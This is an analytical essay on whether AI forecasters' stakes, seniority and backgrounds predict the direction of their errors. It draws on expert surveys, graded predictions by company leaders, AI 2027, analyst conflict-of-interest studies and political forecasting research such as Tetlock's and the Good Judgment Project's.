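*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers who work on AI, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group forecast substantial advances in AI by 2030, a small fall in the share of Americans in the labour force, and economic growth of 2.5% a year, even though economists might be expected to differ from AI staff most on economic questions. Official and private forecasters typically assume annual growth of 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run.

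The researchers also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed humans at many mental and physical tasks. In that case, experts expected growth of around 4% a year and a fall in the share of people in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. The groups did differ on policy. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

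As in LEAP, individuals disagreed even though the medians were similar. Karger and colleagues separated the experts' disagreement about how fast AI will improve from their disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The simplified example below uses invented numbers to show the difference. Each forecaster expects growth of 2% unless AI progress is rapid.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall growth forecast |
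|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4% | 2.4% |
| B | 40% | 4% | 2.8% |
| C | 30% | 3% | 2.3% |
| D | 30% | 8% | 3.8% |

A and B disagree only about the pace of AI, so both would forecast 4% if they learned that progress will be rapid. The same news would widen the gap between C and D from 1.5 points to 5, because they agree about the pace but disagree about the effects of rapid progress. The real experts disagreed mainly in the way C and D do, as did the sceptical and concerned participants in the institute's earlier study of extinction risk.

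Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports results from the tenth LEAP survey, held in June and July 2026. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but they expected a smaller difference between the two scenarios. Some respondents doubted that new treatments would help much where poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high.

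A funder can check forecasts about the pace of AI against benchmarks within a year or two, and so far progress has mostly been faster than forecast. Forecasts of how rapid progress would affect economic growth or health have no such track record. If the funder moved every expert's date for powerful AI earlier, the experts' growth forecasts would rise by different amounts, and knowing which of them were economists and which worked at AI companies would be little help in deciding whom to believe.

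## Test for a stake in the outcome

A forecaster's field is a poor guide to which way to adjust their forecast, so the funder might look instead at what the forecaster stands to gain or lose. If AI advances quickly, staff of AI companies gain money and standing, while surgeons, mathematicians and even AI researchers could lose work.

People with a stake in AI may forecast differently from others for three reasons. Those who profit from fast progress have a motive to predict it publicly, and perhaps to believe it. People with a stake also often have inside knowledge, such as the results of unreleased models. Finally, people who already expect fast progress are the most likely to join an AI company.

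Suppose outsiders typically forecast that some milestone will arrive in 2045, while people who will later join AI companies forecast 2034 before they join. After a year inside, they say 2032 in an anonymous survey and 2030 on a conference stage. Selection accounts for 11 years of the 15-year gap between the outsiders' forecast and the one given on stage. Another two years come from what people learned inside or from their colleagues' enthusiasm, and the last two come from speaking in public. A funder who attributed the whole gap to salesmanship would push the stage forecast back by 15 years, even though motive explains at most four. The gap also doesn't show which forecast is wrong, since the milestone could still arrive in 2030.

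Stakes are also hard to identify. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, owns no shares in the company and earned $76,001 there in 2024. His fortune of about $3.1 billion comes partly from investments in other companies, including the fusion firm Helion, which might gain from AI's demand for electricity. In July, Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who called his OpenAI shares "this huge proportion of my net worth" but still criticised the economics of AI laboratories, arguing that they capture only a fraction of the value their models create. He had also just founded a company, so he may have had stakes on both sides.

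### Dated forecasts by company leaders

Heads of AI companies often talk about the future, but they seldom name both a date and an event that outsiders could verify. These five forecasts come close to doing both.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | did not happen | too fast |
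| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | graded a miss | too fast |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2025 | his company solves a Millennium Prize Problem within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI did so after 20 months | too fast |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | not by September 2025 | too fast |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025 | systems that find new insights are likely in 2026 | AI solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026 | about right |

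AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Musk's forecast, Amodei's forecast and Altman's first forecast as misses. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an unsigned blog post, also concludes that Amodei's forecast had not come true after six months. Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, and Altman's claim about agents is vague enough that a lenient judge could count it as correct.

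Four of the five were too fast, but these forecasts are not a random sample. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions", and its list of 11 leaves out Altman's successful forecast. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four were misses. The one hit was a forecast by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But Yudkowsky had given this a probability of at least 16%, in a debate with the researcher Paul Christiano, who gave it 8%. Scored as probabilities, both forecasts were far too low, so the list's only hit also underestimated AI progress.

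The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) classifies predictions only as failed or still open. Its early entries come mostly from founders of the field, who had a stake in it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess title within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky reportedly expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted. An archive with only these categories cannot show that a group is usually right, or that it sometimes underestimates the pace of progress.

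### Todd's comparison over 18 months

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public most underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly the only group to expect too much, and only by a little. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

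| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists | most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
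| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd took most of his questions from LEAP, the monthly expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. By his count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given and two were much too slow. He also graded the looser numbers in an article he published in March 2025, and judged about three on track and three or four too slow. He blames himself for forecasting a pace between the older trend in AI progress and a faster one that began in 2024.

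The researchers' figure for mathematics comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 people. They expected to wait nearly 30 years for something that took 21 months, so their forecast was about 17 times too long. By Todd's rule, the leaders' predicted waits were at worst three times too short. Measuring the errors as ratios matters because an executive who looks only six months ahead cannot be decades wrong within that period.

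Todd's choice of questions could still skew his count a good deal. Many concern the end of 2026, which had not arrived, so his count leans towards "too slow" for the same reason that early counts of the survey milestones do. He acknowledges that his own median forecast, that frontier companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, may prove too fast. Most of the questions also concern benchmarks and revenue, which rose together. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

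The groups also did not all face the same test. LEAP's members answered the organisers' questions, whereas executives choose which predictions to make and how to word them. Executives' measured accuracy therefore depends far more than LEAP members' on which statements a scorer collects.

In Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of that year was almost exactly right, although OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Todd, answering eight months later, forecast a lower score than that median for a date a year further off. The claim that "almost everyone was too slow" is therefore too strong, even for this benchmark.

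Todd also has a stake in the outcome. His 2025 article argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused it of repeating company hype. He answers them with the new comparison. Even the errors he admits support his case, because they come from expecting too little progress. These are reasons to check whether the comparison leaves out relevant questions, but the scores he cites are public, and they rose faster than most people in LEAP expected.

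A funder could use his rule for executives' short deadlines, reading "within six months" as six to 18 months, but would have no basis for using it to turn a five-year forecast of AGI into a fifteen-year one. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all made roughly five-year forecasts, and none of these has reached its deadline.

### How AI 2027 has held up

Some of the best-known forecasts of fast AI progress come from people outside the AI companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might become superhuman during 2027. It contains many numerical predictions, and its lead authors have graded them.

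Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, gave each measure a pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65 in February 2026 and revised it to about 0.75 in a note added in July. An event the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take 37 months at the February pace and 32 months at the July pace.

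| Measure | Scenario | Reality | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85%, from a start of 72% | 74.5% | too fast |
| OpenAI valued at $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 | too fast |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn | too slow |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38bn | about $65bn | too slow |

The last row comes from Todd. The other rows show how much the overall figure depends on the mix of predictions. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories of prediction first, they got between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging the individual predictions directly gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, which they consider a worse indicator. Their grade for coding time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in their model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the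 graph they had published, which contained an error.

Some of the later improvement may come from a change in which predictions were counted. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9 in August, after dropping old predictions that included the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these, the SWE-bench score, was among the scenario's largest overestimates of progress. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research when the scenario began. That made later progress look slow against the original figures, and a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog says it arguably made the grading too harsh.

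A pace below 1 doesn't show that the authors were biased towards fast progress, because they had called 2027 the most likely year but given later median dates. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and spreads most of the rest over the following decade expects progress to be slightly slower than a 2027 date implies.

By November the error had reversed, and the forecasts looked too slow. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times that rate. It guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such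 a speed-up below 4%. If METR's estimate is right, a funder who had responded to the February grading by assuming slower progress than these forecasters predicted would have made the August forecast worse.

### What the scenario's authors stood to gain

Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and held shares in it, so he could have profited from fast progress. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement that would have limited his criticism of the company. By refusing, he was prepared to lose shares that he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Hannah Getahun of Business Insider reported Altman's reply that OpenAI had never used its power to cancel such shares, so Kokotajlo may not have lost them.

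The authors now have a different stake. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, is a non-profit funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Its fundraising page, Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, describes a donation as a bet on the team. A long slowdown in AI would damage the authors' reputation and probably their income. They also campaign for slower development, and an alarming date helps their case.

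One check on motive is whether forecasters revise their dates only in the direction that suits them. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and reminded readers that they had promised to revise in both directions. Their dates had moved later during 2025. This is good evidence that they respond to results, but weaker evidence about whether their dates are too early on average.

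Selection fits Kokotajlo's history better than motive does. In a 2021 essay, published before he joined OpenAI, he predicted chatbots, AI agents and training runs costing over $100 million. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the essay's technical forecasts held up but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo had expected a bigger surge of AI propaganda than occurred, and an internet split along ideological lines. He believed in fast technical progress before he took the job and after he left it. What he stood to gain was also the same when he was right about technology as when he expected society to change too quickly.

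The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that people who expect superhuman AI soon should not be dismissed as charlatans, since many are well informed and some have impressive forecasting records. He also observes that many people in AI safety and nearby communities have come to hold the same cluster of views. Sincere forecasters could therefore share an error, because they read and hire one another.

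One problem with inside knowledge is that insiders report it themselves. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them four times as productive at coding. METR's study of developers had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of two times. Anthropic's employees see the newest models, but they also work for the company that sells them, and Lifland and colleagues think they probably overestimate the gain.

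### When AI researchers forecast their own job

A stake in the status quo should push forecasts the other way. AI researchers may welcome progress in general, but a machine that does AI research would threaten their livelihood and status. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked how many years it would be before machines could do various jobs.

| Region of first degree | Surgeon | AI researcher | Every job |
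|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 46 | 80 | 131 |
| North America | 41 | 124 | 169 |
| Asia | 31 | 109 | 104 |

In every region, researchers expected their own job to last much longer than a surgeon's, from 1.7 times as long among those trained in Europe to 3.5 times among those trained in Asia. Their stake in their own jobs would explain this, but so would a sincere belief that AI research is harder to automate. That belief was reasonable in 2016, when no machine could do anything like research.

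The figures are also rough. The Asia-trained group put AI research at 109 years and every job at 104, which is impossible because "every job" includes AI research. Each respondent answered only some of the questions, so the two answers come partly from different people. A sixty-year difference in this table is probably meaningful, but a five-year difference is not.

The same researchers' forecasts for mathematics make incumbency a less convincing explanation. Those forecasts were also decades too late, although few of the researchers earned a living from mathematics. If they underestimated machines at abstract reasoning in general, they would have placed the automation of AI research far in the future whether or not it was their own job.

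To separate the explanations, someone would have to ask both professions about both jobs. Suppose AI researchers say 90 years for their own job and 40 for surgery, while surgeons say 60 for AI research and 70 for surgery. Each profession then thinks its own work will last longer than the other's. Subtracting the surgery forecast from the AI research forecast gives 50 years for AI researchers (90 − 40) and −10 for surgeons (60 − 70). The 60-year difference between those results depends on who is answering. If surgeons also said 90 and 40, that difference would be zero, which would favor the plain reading but would not show that the shared forecasts were correct.

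Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer then working at Google, seemed to fit the pattern of predicting early automation for other people's jobs. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger grades this a miss, citing a rise in American radiologists from 30,723 to 36,024. But headcount measures whether AI displaced radiologists, and Hinton's deadline was for AI to outperform them. The survey respondents were also far more cautious about medicine than Hinton, expecting surgeons' work to take at least three decades to automate.

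Automation of AI research may arrive first. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. If they are right, the 2016 forecasts were 69 to 113 years too late. That would show that AI research was easier to automate than researchers had thought, but not whether self-interest had led them to overestimate the difficulty.

### What mathematicians expected

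Mathematics would be a good field for testing whether incumbency affects forecasts, because AI's results there have been clear. But few mathematicians have published forecasts with dates, and quotations from the same mathematician can support opposite conclusions.

Terence Tao, one of the most admired living mathematicians, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI of 2026, properly used, to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so Tao's forecast was about right or slightly too slow. In late 2024, when FrontierMath appeared and the best models solved about 2% of it, Tao thought the hard problems he had seen would remain beyond AI for at least several years. The best score reached 94% in under two years. A writer could therefore quote Tao selectively to portray mathematicians as either far-sighted or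 complacent about AI.

The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute was too dismissive of AI in 2025, but he gave no date. His remark and two forecasts by Tao are not enough to calculate an average error.

People outside mathematics did no better. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had careers that benefit from AI, yet they expected a famous problem to remain unsolved until about 2054. Todd, who expected fast progress and had no mathematical career to protect, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, and LEAP's median expert gave 10%. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an investor in AI, as one of the few who predicted a solution. When Schmidt made that forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt stood to gain from AI and was right, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

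A fair test would set its rules before anyone looked at the answers. It would include every statement made by a mathematician before a cut-off, provided the statement names a date and a checkable result, and pair each with an outsider's forecast of the same result. If mathematicians underestimated the pace of progress by more than outsiders did, incumbency would be a plausible explanation. On present evidence, almost everyone seems to have made the same error.

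### Where researchers measured both stake and error

Financial analysts with different stakes forecast the same company's results at the same time, a comparison that AI forecasting lacks. An investment bank earns fees by selling a company's new shares to the public, and its analysts then advise investors on those shares. Analysts at other firms cover the same company without that tie.

Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations*, found that analysts whose employers had underwritten a company's securities issued more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts of its long-run growth than other analysts did. Their earnings forecasts were generally no higher. The company soon publishes its earnings, so an analyst who inflated that forecast would be caught sooner than one who issued an unjustified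 "buy" rating.

A gap between the recommendations of tied and independent analysts would not by itself show which group was wrong. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) found that shares recommended by tied analysts later performed worse than those recommended by independent ones. If tied analysts had benefited from better inside knowledge, the opposite would have happened, so motive, or excessive faith in their own clients, is the likelier explanation.

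McNichols and Patricia O'Brien (1997), in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage*, found that stock analysts tend to start covering companies they like and drop those they don't. The published forecasts can then be too optimistic on average even if every analyst forecasts honestly, because the pessimists have stopped publishing. Something similar would happen in AI if people who lost faith in fast progress left the field and stopped giving interviews.

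LEAP's industry members gave answers that differed little from the economists'. The organisers will score their forecasts, so they resemble an analyst forecasting next quarter's earnings. A chief executive speaking on a stage is more like an analyst issuing a "buy" rating, and there is more support for correcting the chief executive's forecasts for motive than for correcting those of the company's ordinary staff.

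## Use the longer record of political forecasting

Too few forecasting questions about AI have been resolved to show reliably whether a forecaster's background predicts error. Psychologists have used the thousands of resolved questions in political forecasting to compare people who differ in experience, fame, knowledge and thinking style.

Most of these studies measured the size of forecasting errors, not their direction, and a trait can predict one without the other. Optimists and pessimists can have the same Brier score but need opposite corrections. If senior forecasters miss by ten points and junior ones by twenty, and both groups are too high as often as too low, the funder should give the seniors more weight but has no reason to raise or lower anyone's forecast.

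### Tetlock's experts

From the 1980s until 2003, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from experts in politics, universities, business and journalism. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a total of 82,000 predictions. The larger forecast count is about three times the smaller, probably because questions had three possible outcomes and experts gave each one a probability.

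The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, reports that they barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a 33% chance. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, calls them "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". But they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so having some knowledge helped.

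Beyond that, credentials made little difference. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post about the book, reports that accuracy had no significant relationship with education, years of experience, access to classified information or whether the expert was an academic. Experts were no more accurate within their own speciality than outside it. Left-right ideology didn't predict accuracy either, though forecasters on the left and right could still have erred by the same amount in opposite directions.

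Among the experts Tetlock studied, those more in demand as advisers or media commentators tended to be somewhat more overconfident. The correlation was 0.33, one of 89 that Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) gathered from 16 studies of forecasting skill. Thinking style mattered about as much. Tetlock called people who explain the world through one big idea hedgehogs, and people who draw on many smaller ideas foxes. The foxes' probabilities matched events better, with a correlation of 0.35.

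Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his book's major finding was overconfidence (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). Overconfident experts may expect too much change or too little. Suppose an expert gives 90% to ten events, of which seven happen, and 10% to ten others, of which three happen. The average forecast is 50%, and half the events happened, so raising or lowering every forecast by the same amount would make them less accurate. The forecasts should instead move towards the middle, from 90% to 70% and from 10% to 30%. The expert expected too much change if the 90% forecasts were mostly for upheavals, and too little if they were mostly for things staying as they were.

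The result also complicates Clarke's law, under which distinguished scientists are unreliable only when they call something impossible. Famous experts who are overconfident in Tetlock's sense should be too sure when they call something possible as well as when they call it impossible.

### Senior and junior intelligence analysts

In one government office, senior analysts made better forecasts than junior ones. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Analysts generally counted as senior after four years in the office.

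Mandel and Barnes measured discrimination and calibration separately. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, for example, events given a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time.

Senior analysts were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Given one random event that happened and one that didn't, a senior analyst would have rated the first more likely about 95% of the time, and a junior analyst about 91%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the test treated all 1,514 forecasts as independent although they came from only 15 people, so one or two gifted seniors could have produced the result. Managers also reviewed the forecasts before they went into reports,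 so the scores don't measure the analysts' judgment alone.

Seniority made no difference to the analysts' main fault, which was underconfidence. The forecasts fitted events much better after Mandel and Barnes changed every forecast of 75% to 90% and every forecast of 25% to 10%. With similar changes across the whole scale, the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

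The forecasts of Tetlock's experts would have needed to move towards 50%, but a funder who had read his book and applied the same correction to the Canadian forecasts would have made them worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that reducing a bias requires first knowing its direction and size, and that general warnings against overconfidence may mainly produce underconfidence.

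This study included one measure of direction, which showed that the analysts' average forecast was within a percentage point of the share of events that happened. But the list of events included both changes and non-changes, such as a president being elected and a president not being elected. Expecting too much change would have raised the forecasts for changes and lowered those for non-changes, so the average could still have been correct.

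Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the Canadian results were comparable with Tetlock's. His experts did worst on forecasts that often looked five or more years ahead, and they answered anonymously. Of the Canadian forecasts, 96% looked less than a year ahead, and the analysts had to defend them to their managers. The questions may also have been easy, since more than half of the forecasts had nearly perfect scores. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 more forecasts. It again found underconfidence, and it found no support for easy topics as the explanation for the analysts' skill. Neither study resolves the difference in horizon, which matters more for AI because funders often need forecasts for ten or twenty years ahead.

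### Traits and habits in the Good Judgment Project

In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence community started a four-year forecasting tournament. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, identified the first superforecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed the first two years, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events.

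The table shows how strongly several traits and habits correlated with accuracy. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that someone above average on the trait was also above average in accuracy, assuming both follow a bell curve. A correlation of zero would give 50%.

| Trait or habit | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of above-average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts made per question | 0.49 | 66% |
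| Time spent thinking before forecasting | 0.30 | 60% |
| Score on a test of abstract reasoning | 0.23 | 57% |
| Score on tests of political knowledge | 0.18 to 0.20 | 56% |
| Open-mindedness, from a questionnaire | 0.10 | 53% |
| Being more of a fox than a hedgehog | 0.09 | 53% |

The fox's advantage almost vanished in the study by Mellers and colleagues, perhaps partly because they identified foxes with a single question that asked people which animal they resembled.

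Revising often was the best predictor of accuracy, partly because someone who returns to a question in its last week knows more than someone who answered once in the first. When Mellers and colleagues used only each person's first forecast, the effect disappeared. The researchers who answered AI surveys each gave one set of answers on one day, so a habit of revising wouldn't have improved the forecasts a funder has from them.

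The list of correlations includes neither age nor education. The sample would have been poorly suited to testing either, because the average age was 36, everyone had a degree and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in a later tournament more educated people were slightly more accurate, with correlations of 0.13 in one season and 0.03 in the next. They also report that the h-index, a measure of a scientist's publications and citations, correlated with accuracy at 0.15 in one of two studies and not at all in the other.

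All these correlations are with the Brier score, which measures the size of the error. A funder who knew that a forecaster had scored well on the political knowledge test would have reason to trust the forecast a little more, but wouldn't know whether to raise or lower it.

### Separating bias, information and noise

The same tournament also produced the best evidence on which way forecasts err. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. They reworded the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. A group whose probabilities are consistently too high on such questions expects too much change.

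They illustrate their model with coin tosses. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The table adds the Brier score that each kind of forecaster would get on average.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 25% | 0.19 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.13 |
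| Believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% | 36% | 0.20 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and takes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.25 |

The second and fourth forecasters give each answer equally often. The second's answers vary with the outcome, which is information, while the fourth's vary for no relevant reason, which is noise. The third forecaster has an eleven-point bias, which in this example reduces accuracy much less than the noise does.

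Political events have no coin to inspect, so the model assumes that each event has a hidden score and happens if the score is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression of that score. The model then defines three quantities:

- bias = average impression − average hidden score
- information = the covariance of impressions with hidden scores, meaning how far the two rise and fall together
- noise = the variance of impressions − information

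The model converts an impression into a probability by dividing it by the square root of (1 − information) and finding the share of a standard bell curve below the result. The same impression therefore gives a more extreme probability when the forecaster is better informed. The model also assumes that forecasters don't know their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

The hidden scores have a standard deviation of 1, so a bias of 0.36 is about a third of a standard deviation. Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing the outcome. The estimates are for forecasts on 140 questions, made 30 days before the answers were known. The last column is calculated from the other estimates.

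| Group | Bias | Information | Noise | Average probability of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | +0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 37% |
| Trained teams | +0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 21% |

Change happened about 20% of the time, but untrained people expected far more. Superforecasters showed no clear bias in either direction, since the interval for their bias, about −0.3 to +0.1, includes zero.

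Noise accounts for part of the untrained group's excess. When the right probability is 20%, a forecast has more room to err upwards than downwards. Noise of 1.02 would raise the average forecast from 20% to 28% even with no bias. A group can therefore look alarmed about rare events simply because its members' answers are erratic. Noise in this model doesn't move the median, which is a reason to prefer medians when people estimate small risks.

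Superforecasters' Brier score was 0.08, against 0.19 for untrained individuals. Satopää and colleagues used a model to attribute about half of the improvement to less noise, a third to less bias and a sixth to more information. The effect of changing one of these depends on the other two, so they averaged over every order in which the three could change. They conclude that superforecasters owe more to discipline than to interpreting the news unusually well. The result is slightly circular, because the project picked superforecasters for low scores, and a noisy forecaster is unlikely to keep getting them.

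The effects of training and teamwork are easier to interpret because the project assigned people to them at random. The project designed a short course in probability to reduce bias, but the course worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias, perhaps because the project warned team members about groupthink and encouraged them to consider opposing arguments.

Superforecasters' average forecast did fall below the true frequency of change in the last ten days before a question closed. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to win the contest. Cutting a 5% forecast to 0.5% slightly improves the score whenever nothing happens, which is nearly always, so a forecaster trying to finish first may accept the rare heavy penalty. If so, they underestimated change because of the contest's incentives, not because they believed little would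 change.

The popular claim that superforecasters beat experts has less support than the claim that they beat ordinary participants. Tetlock and Mellers cite a Washington Post column that said the project's methods reportedly produced more accurate forecasts than the intelligence agencies' own. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

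### Rank and reputation in other fields

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), the Australian researchers Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether scientists know which of their peers to believe. They held six workshops for 123 specialists in subjects such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The participants introduced themselves, then rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do on a set of factual questions. The questions had definite answers that few people would know, some from unpublished experiments.

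The participants agreed closely about who the best experts were, even in workshops where most of them had just met. Their ratings of one another rose with years of experience (correlations between 0.49 and 0.84). But the ratings did not significantly predict accuracy in any of the workshops.

Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance. That is right when choosing a single expert, but each workshop had at most 25 people, too few to detect a modest relationship. In five of the six workshops, people with higher status gave slightly better final answers. A rough pooling of the six results gives a correlation of 0.18 between status and accuracy, with an interval from just below zero to 0.37. This is about as strong as the effect of political knowledge in the Good Judgment Project. Averaging everyone's answers after a discussion was safer than relying on the most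 highly regarded person. The average did about as well or better in five of the six workshops and slightly worse in the other.

Academic experts' citations, rank, field and experience with similar research didn't correlate with the accuracy of their forecasts in *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018). The experts forecast how hard people would work at a dull task under 15 different incentives. The task, described in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), was to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. The experts' average forecast beat 96% of the individual ones. As a group, the experts came closer than non-experts to the actual results, but they were no better at ordering the incentives from weakest to strongest.

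Burgman and colleagues scored an answer ten times too high the same as one ten times too low, and DellaVigna and Pope also reported correlations with accuracy. Neither study therefore shows whether senior people tend to err in one direction.

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* does report which way forecasts erred. Scientists in charge of trials estimated the probability of three kinds of success.

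| Outcome | Average forecast | Actual frequency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial meets its main scientific goal | 60% | 43% | 16 points too high |
| It recruits enough patients | 79% | 43% | 36 points too high |
| It finishes on time | 72% | 13% | 59 points too high |

These investigators knew the projects well and had a stake in their success, and they erred in the direction you would expect from people with that stake. Outsiders might have been equally hopeful, so without their forecasts on the same trials, nobody can tell how much of the error the stake explains. Across the three rows, investigators were much less wrong about whether the treatment would work than about how long the work would take. Heads of AI companies, whose short deadlines have mostly slipped, may be making a similar mistake.

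### Which findings should carry over to AI

The weak relationship between seniority and accuracy probably holds for AI forecasts too. It appears among political experts, life scientists and economists, and the largest plausible effects are modest. Burgman and colleagues note that experience improves judgement where feedback is quick and personal, as in weather forecasting. An AI researcher learns within months whether a forecast of next year's benchmark score was accurate, but might wait a whole career to learn the same about a forecast of human-level AI. If seniority helps at all, it should help with short-term forecasts like those of benchmark scores.

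Averaging should improve AI forecasts too. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that a simple average works almost entirely by reducing noise, so it would leave most of any shared bias in place.

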